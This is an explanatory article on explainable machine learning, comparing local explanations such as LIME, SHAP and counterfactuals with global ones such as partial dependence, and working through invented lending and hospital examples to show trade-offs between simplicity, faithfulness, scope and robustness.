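# Local and global explanations of machine-learning models: the trade-off between simplicity, faithfulness and scope

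## What an explanation of a model is, and how a local one differs from a global one

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a statement, simple enough for a person to follow, about how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. A local explanation covers one decision, or inputs close to one case, such as which details of an applicant's file led a bank's model to turn down the loan. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all the inputs its makers intend it for, such as how its scores vary with income across the whole population of applicants. Work on both kinds is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning. An applicant who did not get the loan may want a local explanation to learn what to change, while the bank's staff or a regulator may want a global one to judge whether the model behaves acceptably overall.

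### Models and black boxes

A machine-learning model is a trained function. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and a training algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers until its outputs closely fit those outcomes. The trained function then takes the features of a new case, such as income, age and existing debt, and returns a score or a decision. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that ordinary training does not stop a model from relying on features that merely happen to correlate with the outcome. They add that models tend to do well only on new cases that resemble the training data.

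In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for anybody to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, or if a company keeps it secret, as with COMPAS, a score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. Anyone with access to a black box can still query it by feeding in an input, recording the output, then changing the input and trying again. Many explanation methods need only these queries, so they work on any model whatever its internals and are usually called "model-agnostic".

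Such methods describe the model, not the part of the world it makes predictions about, and readers easily confuse the two. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, a survey by Weld and Bansal (2018), recounts a medical case in which a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk. This was a correct description of the model, but it would be absurd to conclude that asthma protects patients from dying of pneumonia. The researchers who checked the data concluded that asthma patients probably died less often because they received prompt and aggressive treatment.

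In a simulation in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a model on a small sample of random data, in which none of the twenty features was related to the outcome. The model learned chance patterns. One explanation method showed that the model's predictions relied on the features. Another, which measures how much a feature helps predictions on fresh data, showed that all twenty were irrelevant. Both results were correct because the methods measure different things.

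### Local and global explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a local explanation that describes a small change to an input that would have changed the model's decision. Partial dependence, a global method, gives the model's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value for every input and the other features stay as they are.

Local and global explanations can differ because a feature need not have the same effect in every case. An interaction occurs when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The pneumonia model contained an explicit term for the pair of age and cancer, and although predicted risk generally rose with age, that term put younger cancer patients at higher risk than older ones. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, borrow a more everyday example. Someone who hears that a creature has six legs and four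 wings believes it is a bee, and would accept that it is a spider only on hearing that it has both eight legs and no wings. Giving each feature a single weight does not adequately show whether the belief depends on the legs, on the wings, or weakly on both. Heterogeneity is the broader term for how much a feature's effect varies from case to case around its average, and interactions produce it when the other features differ between people.

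### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

Many explanations take the form of a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one. A developer picks a set of inputs, runs the complicated model on each, and trains a readable model, such as a small decision tree or a weighted sum of a few features, to reproduce those outputs rather than predict the real outcomes. A global surrogate imitates the complicated model everywhere, while a local one imitates it near a single case.

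Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's on a stated set of inputs. Papers measure it differently. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) uses the share of decisions on which surrogate and model agree, along with separate rates for positive and negative decisions. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root mean squared difference over 50,000 artificial inputs within a fixed distance of the case. *ExplainReduce* (2025) averages the error over the data, so a lower "fidelity" is, oddly, better, as the paper itself notes.

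A fidelity score, by any measure, means little without knowing which inputs it was computed on. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, a 2022 paper on the fairness of explanations, fitted global surrogates to black boxes and compared the surrogates' accuracy across subgroups of people. The gaps ranged from 0 to 13.5%, so a surrogate with fairly good average fidelity could still match the model noticeably less well for one group.

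The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs over which it should hold. Poyiadzi and colleagues call this coverage. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on a toy problem with two features, chose one case, and fitted linear surrogates to the network's decisions inside circles of different sizes around that case. In the largest circle, the surrogate gave the first feature a positive weight. When they shrank the circle, the weight turned negative and the surrogate matched the network better. Someone who saw only one of these surrogates, without knowing the size of its circle, could get the wrong sign for the neighbourhood that mattered to them. Mittelstadt and colleagues hold that people can rely on an approximation only if they know where it is accurate and where it fails, and they describe a three-way trade-off between its simplicity, its accuracy and the size of the domain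 it covers.

An explanation with perfect fidelity matches all of a model's outputs, but it is faithful only if it is also true of what the model computes. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Since both features correlate with race in the data she has worked with, a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that mentions race. That rule would have high fidelity but would misdescribe the computation. She thinks something like this happened with COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that included race and concluded that the score depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal record. A surrogate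 fitted to recorded scores cannot by itself show whether it does.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would warn them of errors, but the highlights would have no connection with how the classifier works. Human approval and improved human performance are therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any approximation loses information and will fail on some input. An explanation might then be faithful enough for some models or regions of the input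 space, and not for others.

### LIME and Shapley values

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a linear surrogate fitted near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a text, the program makes many variants by deleting words at random, queries the model on each, and gives every variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. It then looks for a weighted sum $g$, limited to a small number of words, that keeps the following error low:

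$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's output on a variant, $z'$ records which words the variant keeps, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original case $x$. The weights in $g$ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the words that most influenced the decision included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues note that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that matters near one case may hardly matter overall, and vice versa.

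Shapley values divide a prediction among its features. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to share out a payoff among players who produced it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely known SHAP method on it. Start from the model's average output, reveal the features of the case one at a time, and note how far each one moves the expected output. Because the order can matter, average over all orders. Suppose the expected output is 10 with nothing revealed, 12 with only the first feature, 14 with only the second, and 20 with both. The first feature adds 2 if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its share is 4; the second adds 4 or 8, so its share is 6; and the shares account for the whole rise from 10 to 20. In general, for a set of features $F$, with $v(S)$ the expected output once the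 features in $S$ are known, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from its features, only this method has three properties. The contributions add up to the prediction. A missing feature gets no credit. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its credit does not fall. This uniqueness holds only once someone has decided what the model's output "with only the first feature" means.

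### Why methods query the model on unrealistic inputs

That decision is awkward because most models cannot run with a feature left blank, so some value has to be filled in. Lundberg and Lee define the model's output when features are missing as its average output over the values those features tend to take given the known ones. That average is hard to compute, so a common shortcut draws the missing values as though they were independent of the known ones. Partial dependence and LIME also ignore how features are related, the first when it gives everyone the same value of one feature and the second when it deletes words without regard to grammar. The resulting inputs often combine feature values that rarely occur together in real data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of shuffling pregnancy status in a model that also includes gender, which produces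 pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

If two features always move together in the data, real cases alone cannot reveal which one the model uses. An investigator can find out by querying the model on inputs that separate them. In Rudin's example, an investigator who could change only race, holding age and record fixed, would soon learn whether the model responded to race.

Explanation methods that shuffle or replace a feature's values can force the model to extrapolate. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on only one feature, added a second feature strongly correlated with it, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed the first feature, as they should. Where one feature was high and the other low, there were no data, and the predictions depended on both. Shuffling the second feature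 produced many of these combinations, so an irrelevant feature could look important. The forest did respond to the second feature there, so the finding was true of the model, but in a region where almost no real case falls. Molnar and colleagues note that even independent features can cause trouble if a method tries evenly spaced values of a skewed feature, because many of those values will lie in the gap between ordinary cases and outliers.

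One remedy is to fill in absent features only with values that plausibly accompany the known ones. This keeps the queries realistic but changes what the explanation measures, because a feature the model never uses can now receive credit for carrying information about one it does use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice between realistic and unrealistic queries depends on what the explanation is for. Unrealistic queries are hard to avoid if someone wants to know which inputs the model responds to. The choice remains open in lending. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proves that Shapley values generally change if one fills in absent features from a fixed reference applicant, or averages log odds instead of probabilities. Two lenders with the same model and the same applicant could therefore report different contributions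 without either making an arithmetic mistake.

### A lender with two districts

We can check explanations of an invented lender's model against the truth, because the whole model fits in two lines. The lender knows two things about each applicant: income (z), scaled to run from -1 to 1, and district (A or B).

- In district A the score is 0.5 + 0.4z.
- In district B the score is 0.5 - 0.4z.

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. Half the applicants live in each district, and incomes in both are spread evenly over the whole range.

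Ana lives in district A and has an income of z = -0.25, so her score is 0.5 + 0.4 × (-0.25) = 0.40. Ben lives in district B and has an income of z = 0.25, so his score is 0.5 - 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.40. The lender refuses them both.

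## The case for explaining one decision: counterfactuals

Ana might want to understand why the lender refused her, dispute the refusal, or learn how to get a loan next time. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that a single true statement can serve all three purposes. In their example, a refused applicant who earns £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. She now knows that her income counted against her. She has grounds to object if the lender recorded it wrongly, and otherwise she can aim for £45,000.

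A counterfactual explanation lists the features that would have had to differ for the decision to change, gives their new values, and keeps everything else the same. It describes how the output depends on facts about the applicant but leaves out the model's calculation. A bank can therefore explain a decision by a network with millions of parameters while keeping the network secret, which matters to firms that want to protect trade secrets or stop applicants from gaming the model. Wachter and colleagues want organisations to give such explanations for favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones.

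Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed input and reading the result. Mittelstadt and colleagues, the same three researchers, later point out that their worries about where a surrogate is accurate hardly apply to counterfactuals. But a counterfactual has a very narrow scope. It covers the real input and the altered one, and nothing around or between them.

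### How to compute a counterfactual

Where training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, the search for a counterfactual holds them fixed and adjusts the input. Let $x$ be the original case, $f$ the model, $y'$ the output we want and $x'$ a candidate counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the wanted output, and the second is the distance between the candidate and the original case. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. If $\lambda$ is small, the search stays very close to the original case. In practice, one solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$. An optimiser that can train the model can also run this search. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several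 random points and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck on a solution that is only better than its immediate neighbours. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

Features come in different units, so the distance has to put them on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). To find it, take the feature's median, measure how far each person is from it, and take the median of those distances. The total distance is then

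$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A £5,000 rise counts as small if incomes in the data vary a lot and large if they vary little. The standard deviation would work similarly, but a few extreme values can distort it more.

Minimising the sum of absolute changes, instead of the sum of their squares, favours counterfactuals that alter few features. Suppose the score has to rise by 1, and that one scaled unit of the first feature adds 1 to the score while one scaled unit of the second adds 0.5. Changing only the first feature gives a total change of 1. Changing the first by 0.8 and the second by 0.4 also raises the score by 1, but the total is 1.2. If the changes are squared, the single change still totals 1, but the mixture totals only 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, so the search prefers the mixture. Squaring gives small changes little weight, so the search spreads them over many features,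 and the resulting counterfactual is longer and harder to follow.

### A worked case: predicting law students' grades

Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network (941 weights) that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school entrance exam (LSAT) score. They chose data on which models are known to pick up a bias against black students. For each student, they looked for the smallest change that would produce an average predicted grade, which is 0 in this dataset. One black student had a predicted grade of -0.77. The table shows this student's counterfactual under three definitions of distance.

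| | GPA | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 3.3 | 28.0 | black |
| Squared changes, no scaling | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared changes, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Without scaling, the search tended to change GPA, because GPAs span a much smaller range than exam scores. It gave another student a GPA of -1.6. It also treated race, which the data code as 0 or 1, as continuous and at first gave this student a value of -0.3. Wachter and colleagues fixed that by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the nearer result. The final explanation is that the student would have had an average predicted grade if the student had scored 33.5 on the LSAT and been white.

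That is evidence that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged does not show that the feature was irrelevant. The final counterfactuals for the three white students in the example change only the LSAT score, although the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistics are better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

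They also trained a similar network to predict diabetes risk from eight features, and looked for changes that would give each woman in the data a risk score of 0.5. This time they kept every feature within the range seen in the training data. For one woman, a two-hour insulin level of 154.3 would have given a score of 0.51. For another, both her glucose and insulin would have had to differ.

### Contrastive explanation

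Another argument for counterfactuals is that they resemble the explanations people give each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, often something they expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton held that the answer has to cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the alternative. Ana wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, so a good answer can leave out everything that would have been the same either way.

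Everyday explanations are also selective. An event may have a very long chain of causes, but people pick out one or two that matter to the listener. Miller's review concluded that people prefer contrastive explanations for psychological reasons, not only because they are shorter.

It is unclear how much this supports counterfactuals. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks older theories can handle those that are. And if people prefer a form of explanation, that is evidence that they find it plausible, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model. A counterfactual also has to suit the person receiving it, and Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that a method that returns one alternative case may return one that is irrelevant to that person's concern. For example, an applicant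 who suspects discrimination learns little from being told what income they would have needed.

### Ana's and Ben's counterfactuals

The invented lender's model is small enough for us to find counterfactuals by hand. Raising Ana's income from -0.25 to 0 would reverse the refusal, because it gives a score of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.50, which is just enough. Moving her to district B on her present income would also reverse it, with a score of 0.5 - 0.4 × (-0.25) = 0.60.

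The change in income is nearer than the change of district under the distance formula. Incomes are spread evenly from -1 to 1, so their MAD is 0.5, and a rise of 0.25 has a distance of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. If the districts are coded as 0 and 1 and half the applicants live in each, the median is 0.5 and everyone is 0.5 away from it, so the MAD is 0.5 and a move has a distance of 1 / 0.5 = 2. If slightly more than half the applicants lived in district A, the MAD would be 0 and the formula would divide by zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026), a comparison of counterfactual methods, uses the standard deviation in such cases.

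So the lender tells Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 0. This is true, and it gives her a target, but it doesn't tell her that her district mattered or that a higher income lowers the score in district B. Even giving her both counterfactuals could mislead her. Either change alone would have been enough, but if she moved to district B for a better-paid job and her income rose to 0.1, she would score 0.5 - 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46, and the lender would refuse her again.

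For Ben, lowering his income from 0.25 to 0 gives 0.50, and moving to district A gives 0.60. The lower income is his nearest counterfactual by the same distances. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, discuss advice to earn less as the common-sense example of a recommendation nobody should give, since it would make sense only for someone who cared about nothing but the loan. They think it unrealistic to expect a real credit model to learn such a rule, or anyone to let it.

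Ben's counterfactual is useless as advice, but it is better evidence about the model than Ana's. It shows that a higher income can count against an applicant, which Ana's letter does not show, and he could take that to the lender or a regulator. However, Ben's letter does not show that the effect is confined to his district. Someone who generalised from it would be wrong about Ana, just as Ana would be wrong about Ben if she generalised from her own letter.

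### Many counterfactuals for one case

Ana's two counterfactuals are both true, and only a definition of distance puts one ahead of the other. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show how much can depend on that definition. They imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom a model refuses a loan. They list five changes that would reverse the decision, including these two:

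- an income of €28,000, and being a man
- an income of €26,000, a permanent job, and being a year older

The first counterfactual changes fewer features (two against three), but the second is at a smaller straight-line distance (1.025 against 1.044), with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. Both measures are standard definitions of the best counterfactual. The woman finds out that the model uses gender under only one of them, even if the lender is honest and chose its definition long before she applied. A dishonest lender could choose the definition afterwards. Hinns and colleagues add that many programs search only some of the possible changes, so a different random starting point can also produce a different explanation.

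Scaling by the data is somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view, as Barocas and colleagues argue. One lender's data might make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure reflects how much money, effort or time the applicant would need to make the change. That differs from person to person, and to estimate it, a lender would have to learn about people's health, families and plans, which would intrude on their privacy.

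The usual reply is to give people several different counterfactuals and let them choose, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. This helps someone who cannot make the first change on the list. But each extra counterfactual discloses more of the model. Barocas and colleagues think enough of them, or an interactive tool that lets applicants try out changes, would eventually reveal the whole model. Firms that adopted counterfactuals to protect their models would then have less reason to use them.

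Barocas and colleagues also object that the smallest change that would have reversed a decision need not involve the features that counted most against the applicant. Offering more counterfactuals does not fully answer this objection. An applicant whose income fell just short may have lost far more points for something she cannot change. If that was her race, an explanation based on the easiest change could hide this and leave her believing that she could have controlled the outcome.

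### Acting on a counterfactual

Counterfactuals compare well with surrogates as guides to action, at least in theory. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, consider drivers who can spend money to lower their insurance premium. Suppose a device that records how someone drives costs £200, a surrogate predicts that installing it will cut the premium by £300, and the insurer's model in fact cuts it by £100. A driver who trusts the surrogate loses £100. Vo and colleagues prove that a surrogate is safe for everyone, whatever their costs, only if it never overstates the benefit of a change that would lower the premium. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee this. A counterfactual that states the new premium cannot cause such a loss, because the driver can compare the true saving with the cost.

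The proof assumes that people either make exactly the recommended change or do nothing. Barocas and colleagues point out that real people fall short of a target or overshoot it. A model might favour applicants with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who waited too long would lose the benefit. One remedy is to train models in which a feature can push the score in only one direction. Another is to recommend a range instead of a single value. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method for computing regions of counterfactuals that stay valid under small disturbances.

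A harder problem is that changing one feature may change others. In another example from Barocas and colleagues, a model uses income and length of employment, and an applicant learns that she needs a higher income. If she gets it by changing jobs, her length of employment falls to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, her length of employment grows too, so she needs a smaller raise than the one in the counterfactual. She may not even know that the model uses length of employment. The counterfactual is still true of the model because it assumes that everything else stays the same, but she has no way of meeting that condition.

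In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) try to fix this with a causal model, a set of equations for how the features affect one another in real life. They use "recourse" to mean the actions a person can take to get an unfavourable decision reversed. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000 and is refused. Ordinary counterfactuals would raise the salary to $100,000 or the balance to $30,000.

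Now suppose people save 30% of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + a personal amount. The calculation has three steps.

1. Work out the personal amount from the applicant's present figures: $25,000 - 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Change the salary, say to $85,000.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

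A raise of $10,000, about 13%, is therefore enough, instead of the $25,000 in the ordinary counterfactual. Ignoring causes can also make advice fail. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield there, but the lower temperature at that height cancels the gain. They prove that acting on an ordinary counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features a person changes have no effect on any others.

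Their method also separates features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score, and those that never change. In a test on German credit data, the older approach recommended that a 32-year-old man classed as risky wait six years. Theirs recommended that he wait one year and borrow $800 less, since a smaller loan also shortens the repayment period in their causal model. Across 50 refused applicants, the older recommendations required on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another.

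These percentages show only how much effort people could save if the equations in Karimi and colleagues' causal model were right. The researchers used that model both to find the actions requiring the least effort and to compare the two approaches, so their own could not do worse. They estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data, and nobody followed the advice to see whether it worked.

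Wachter and colleagues had left causes out on purpose. Someone checking a lender's records for mistakes can treat the features as independent, because one wrong entry does not alter the others. They also thought it would be extremely difficult to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. Both sides have a point, and they are largely discussing different uses. Ana can understand or dispute a refusal without a causal model, because both depend on what the lender's model did with the figures it had. She does need some causal knowledge, her own or the lender's, to plan what to do next. Adding that knowledge raises a further difficulty, because causal limits may leave some groups with fewer available actions than others (*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026).

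### When the lender retrains the model

Even a feasible change takes time, and lenders routinely retrain their credit models as the economy and borrowers' habits change. Borrowers who act on earlier explanations can also shift the data and prompt retraining. A new model is especially likely to invalidate the nearest counterfactual, because it lies at the edge of approval. Ana's target income of 0 gives her a score of exactly 0.50, the approval threshold. If the retrained model scored applicants in district A at 0.49 + 0.4z, she could reach that income and still miss approval by 0.01.

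Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often counterfactuals stop working when the model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals with several methods, and tested them on 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had slightly different weights, and others were retrained from a new random start, on different data or with a different architecture. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked on an average of only 52% of the altered networks for a set of credit data, and on 59% to 68% for the other three datasets. Yet retraining on a resampled version of the data changed only about 5% of the networks' decisions, averaged over the four datasets.

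Newer methods do far better. RobX adds random noise to a candidate and checks that the model's favourable output is stable. If it isn't, RobX moves the candidate towards a real favourable case that passes the test. BetaRCE tests candidates on a collection of retrained models. On the credit data, the three strongest methods produced counterfactuals that survived 98% to 100% of the changes, but these were roughly two to three times as far from the applicant as those from Wachter and colleagues' method. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method that controls this trade-off between robustness and distance with a single setting, the minimum average probability of approval that a collection of models must give.

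Counterfactuals do not always need extra distance to survive a change in the model. On the credit data, APΔS, a method with a mathematical guarantee against small random changes to a network's weights, produced closer counterfactuals than Wachter and colleagues' method, and a larger share of them (95%) stayed valid. On breast cancer data, however, only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. The guarantee held for the changes it covered, but those changes altered the fewest decisions. Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that a claim of robustness means little without a description of the model changes behind it. Their benchmark did not cover features that people cannot change, the causal effects of one feature on another, or the time a change takes, so it does not show whether people could carry out the more robust recommendations.

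The law could offer an alternative to robust counterfactuals. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the stated changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. The lender then bears the risk that its new model would have refused the applicant. A robust counterfactual instead puts the burden on the applicant, who usually has to change more than the present model requires.

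## The case for describing the whole model: partial dependence

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model and a regulator deciding whether to allow it both need to know how it behaves in general. Freiesleben's doctoral thesis, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (2023), gives the example of a model that predicts strokes. An engineer checking how the model uses age and a scientist looking for unknown risk factors both have global questions about it.

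Partial dependence is among the most popular ways to answer global questions, according to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026). In the stroke example, the model's average predicted risk rises with both age and body-mass index. The age curve needs an axis up to 0.4, while the body-mass index curve stays between about 0.095 and 0.113, so the engineer can see that the model relies far more on age.

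*Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* describes models that estimate the probability of a particular operation from measurements of how a patient walks. The features are clinically relevant, but each probability is a sum over many small decision trees, so it is hard to see how the features produce it. The developers therefore drew partial dependence plots to understand the models overall.

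### Definition and estimate

Friedman (2001) proposed partial dependence in *Greedy function approximation* because people cannot draw a function of many inputs. A graph can show how a model's output varies with one or two features. If the model has more, one could fix the others at chosen values and plot the output against the remaining one or two, but the plot may change with the values chosen. Friedman instead averages the output over the values that the other features take in the population.

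Let $f$ be the model, $x_j$ the feature of interest and $x_{-j}$ all the other features. The partial dependence of the model on feature $j$ at the value $v$ is

$$PD_j(v)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(v,X_{-j})\bigr]=\int f(v,x_{-j})\,p(x_{-j})\,dx_{-j}$$

Here $p(x_{-j})$ is how common each combination of the other features is among all cases, whatever their value of feature $j$. Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so in practice one uses a dataset of $n$ cases:

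$$\widehat{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(v,x^{(i)}_{-j}\bigr)$$

Each point on the curve is the model's average output when feature $j$ is set to $v$ in every row of the data. Computing this average for different values of $v$ gives the full curve. The method works with any type of model.

### A calculation by hand

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay after an operation:

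days = 1 + age / 20, plus 2 if the patient smokes

The hospital has data on four patients. The last two columns of the table give the model's predictions when we set every patient to "non-smoker" and then to "smoker", without changing their ages.

| Patient | Age | Smokes | Actual prediction | As non-smoker | As smoker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 40 | no | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 60 | no | 4 | 4 | 6 |
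| Elena | 60 | yes | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Farid | 80 | yes | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 60 | | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The partial dependence on smoking is 4 days for non-smokers and 6 days for smokers. The difference of 2 days is exactly what the model adds for smoking.

Comparing the actual predictions would give a different answer. The model predicts an average of 6.5 days for the two smokers and 3.5 for the two non-smokers, a difference of 3. The extra day comes from age, because the smokers are on average 20 years older and the model adds a day for every 20 years. Partial dependence removes the age difference by using the same four ages for both averages.

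### What the curve gets right

The curve recovered the smoking term because the model is additive in smoking, which means that its output is the sum of a part that depends only on smoking and a part that depends only on everything else. In general, if $f(x)=g(x_j)+h(x_{-j})$, then

$$PD_j(v)=g(v)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X_{-j})\bigr]$$

The second term is the same for every $v$, so the curve is $g$ shifted by a constant. In the hospital example, $g$ is 0 or 2 and the constant is 4, so the curve is 4 or 6. This holds however complicated $h$ is, with any number of interactions among the other features. A similar result holds when $g$ and $h$ are multiplied instead of added. If smoking made every stay 1.5 times as long, the curve would be 1.5 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers.

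Real models can come close to this. In *Greedy Function Approximation*, Friedman predicted the incomes of 9,409 shopping-mall customers from their answers to thirteen other questions. His model was a sum of small decision trees. When each tree could use only one feature, which ruled out interactions, the model's average error was 60% of the error from giving everyone the same best guess. Larger trees that allowed interactions reduced this only to 59%. Friedman therefore used the simpler model, whose partial dependence curves completely describe what each feature contributes.

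In a model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, allowing interactions between features cut the relative error from 57% to 43%. The model hardly responded to gallium when there was very little zirconium, and vice versa, but each had more effect as the other increased. Friedman showed this by computing partial dependence for both elements at once, which gives a surface instead of a curve. He recommended plotting strongly interacting features together, but warned that a set of such plots can seldom give a complete picture of a model. When a feature raises some predictions and lowers others, its effects can cancel out in the average.

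### When a curve shows cause and effect

A curve for smoking describes what happens to the prediction when someone changes an entry in the data. It does not automatically describe what would happen to a patient who stopped smoking. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, worked out when it does. They noticed that Friedman's formula is identical to one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl had published in 1993 for estimating causal effects without an experiment:

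$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_j=v)]=\int \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j=v,\,X_{-j}=x_{-j}]\;p(x_{-j})\,dx_{-j}$$

The left side of Pearl's formula is the average outcome if somebody intervened to set the feature to $v$ for everyone. The right side contains the expected outcome given all the features, which a good predictive model approximates. Replacing that expected outcome with the model's prediction turns the formula into partial dependence.

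Pearl's formula holds only if the other features meet the "back-door criterion", which has two parts:

- None of the other features is an effect of the feature of interest.
- The other features block every "back-door path", a route by which the feature and the outcome could be related without one causing the other, usually through a common cause.

Suppose smoking raises blood pressure and high blood pressure lengthens hospital stays. If blood pressure is in the model, the smoking curve leaves out this part of the harm because it holds blood pressure fixed. Suppose also that poorer patients smoke more and stay longer for reasons unrelated to smoking. If the model does not include income, the curve may include some of poverty's effect. Adding features doesn't always fix this, because adjusting for a variable that two causes both influence can create a misleading association between them.

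Zhao and Hastie applied this to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not cause any of the other features, such as crime or distance from the centre, and that those features block all the back-door paths. They trained three kinds of model, and the curves suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, where prices drop. They left open whether pollution causes the drop or the models lack some other feature that does.

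Distance from the city's employment centres gave a more surprising result. Houses farther out cost more in the raw data, but the model's predictions fall with distance when the other features stay fixed, with most of the fall very close to the centres. Zhao and Hastie's explanation is that people will pay to live near the centre, but central areas may have more crime, which lowers prices. If so, crime is an effect of location, so the first condition fails and the curve shows at most the direct effect of distance, not its total effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proposes drawing separate curves for total and direct dependence. That requires an explicit causal model, which can be hard to identify in practice, as *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out.

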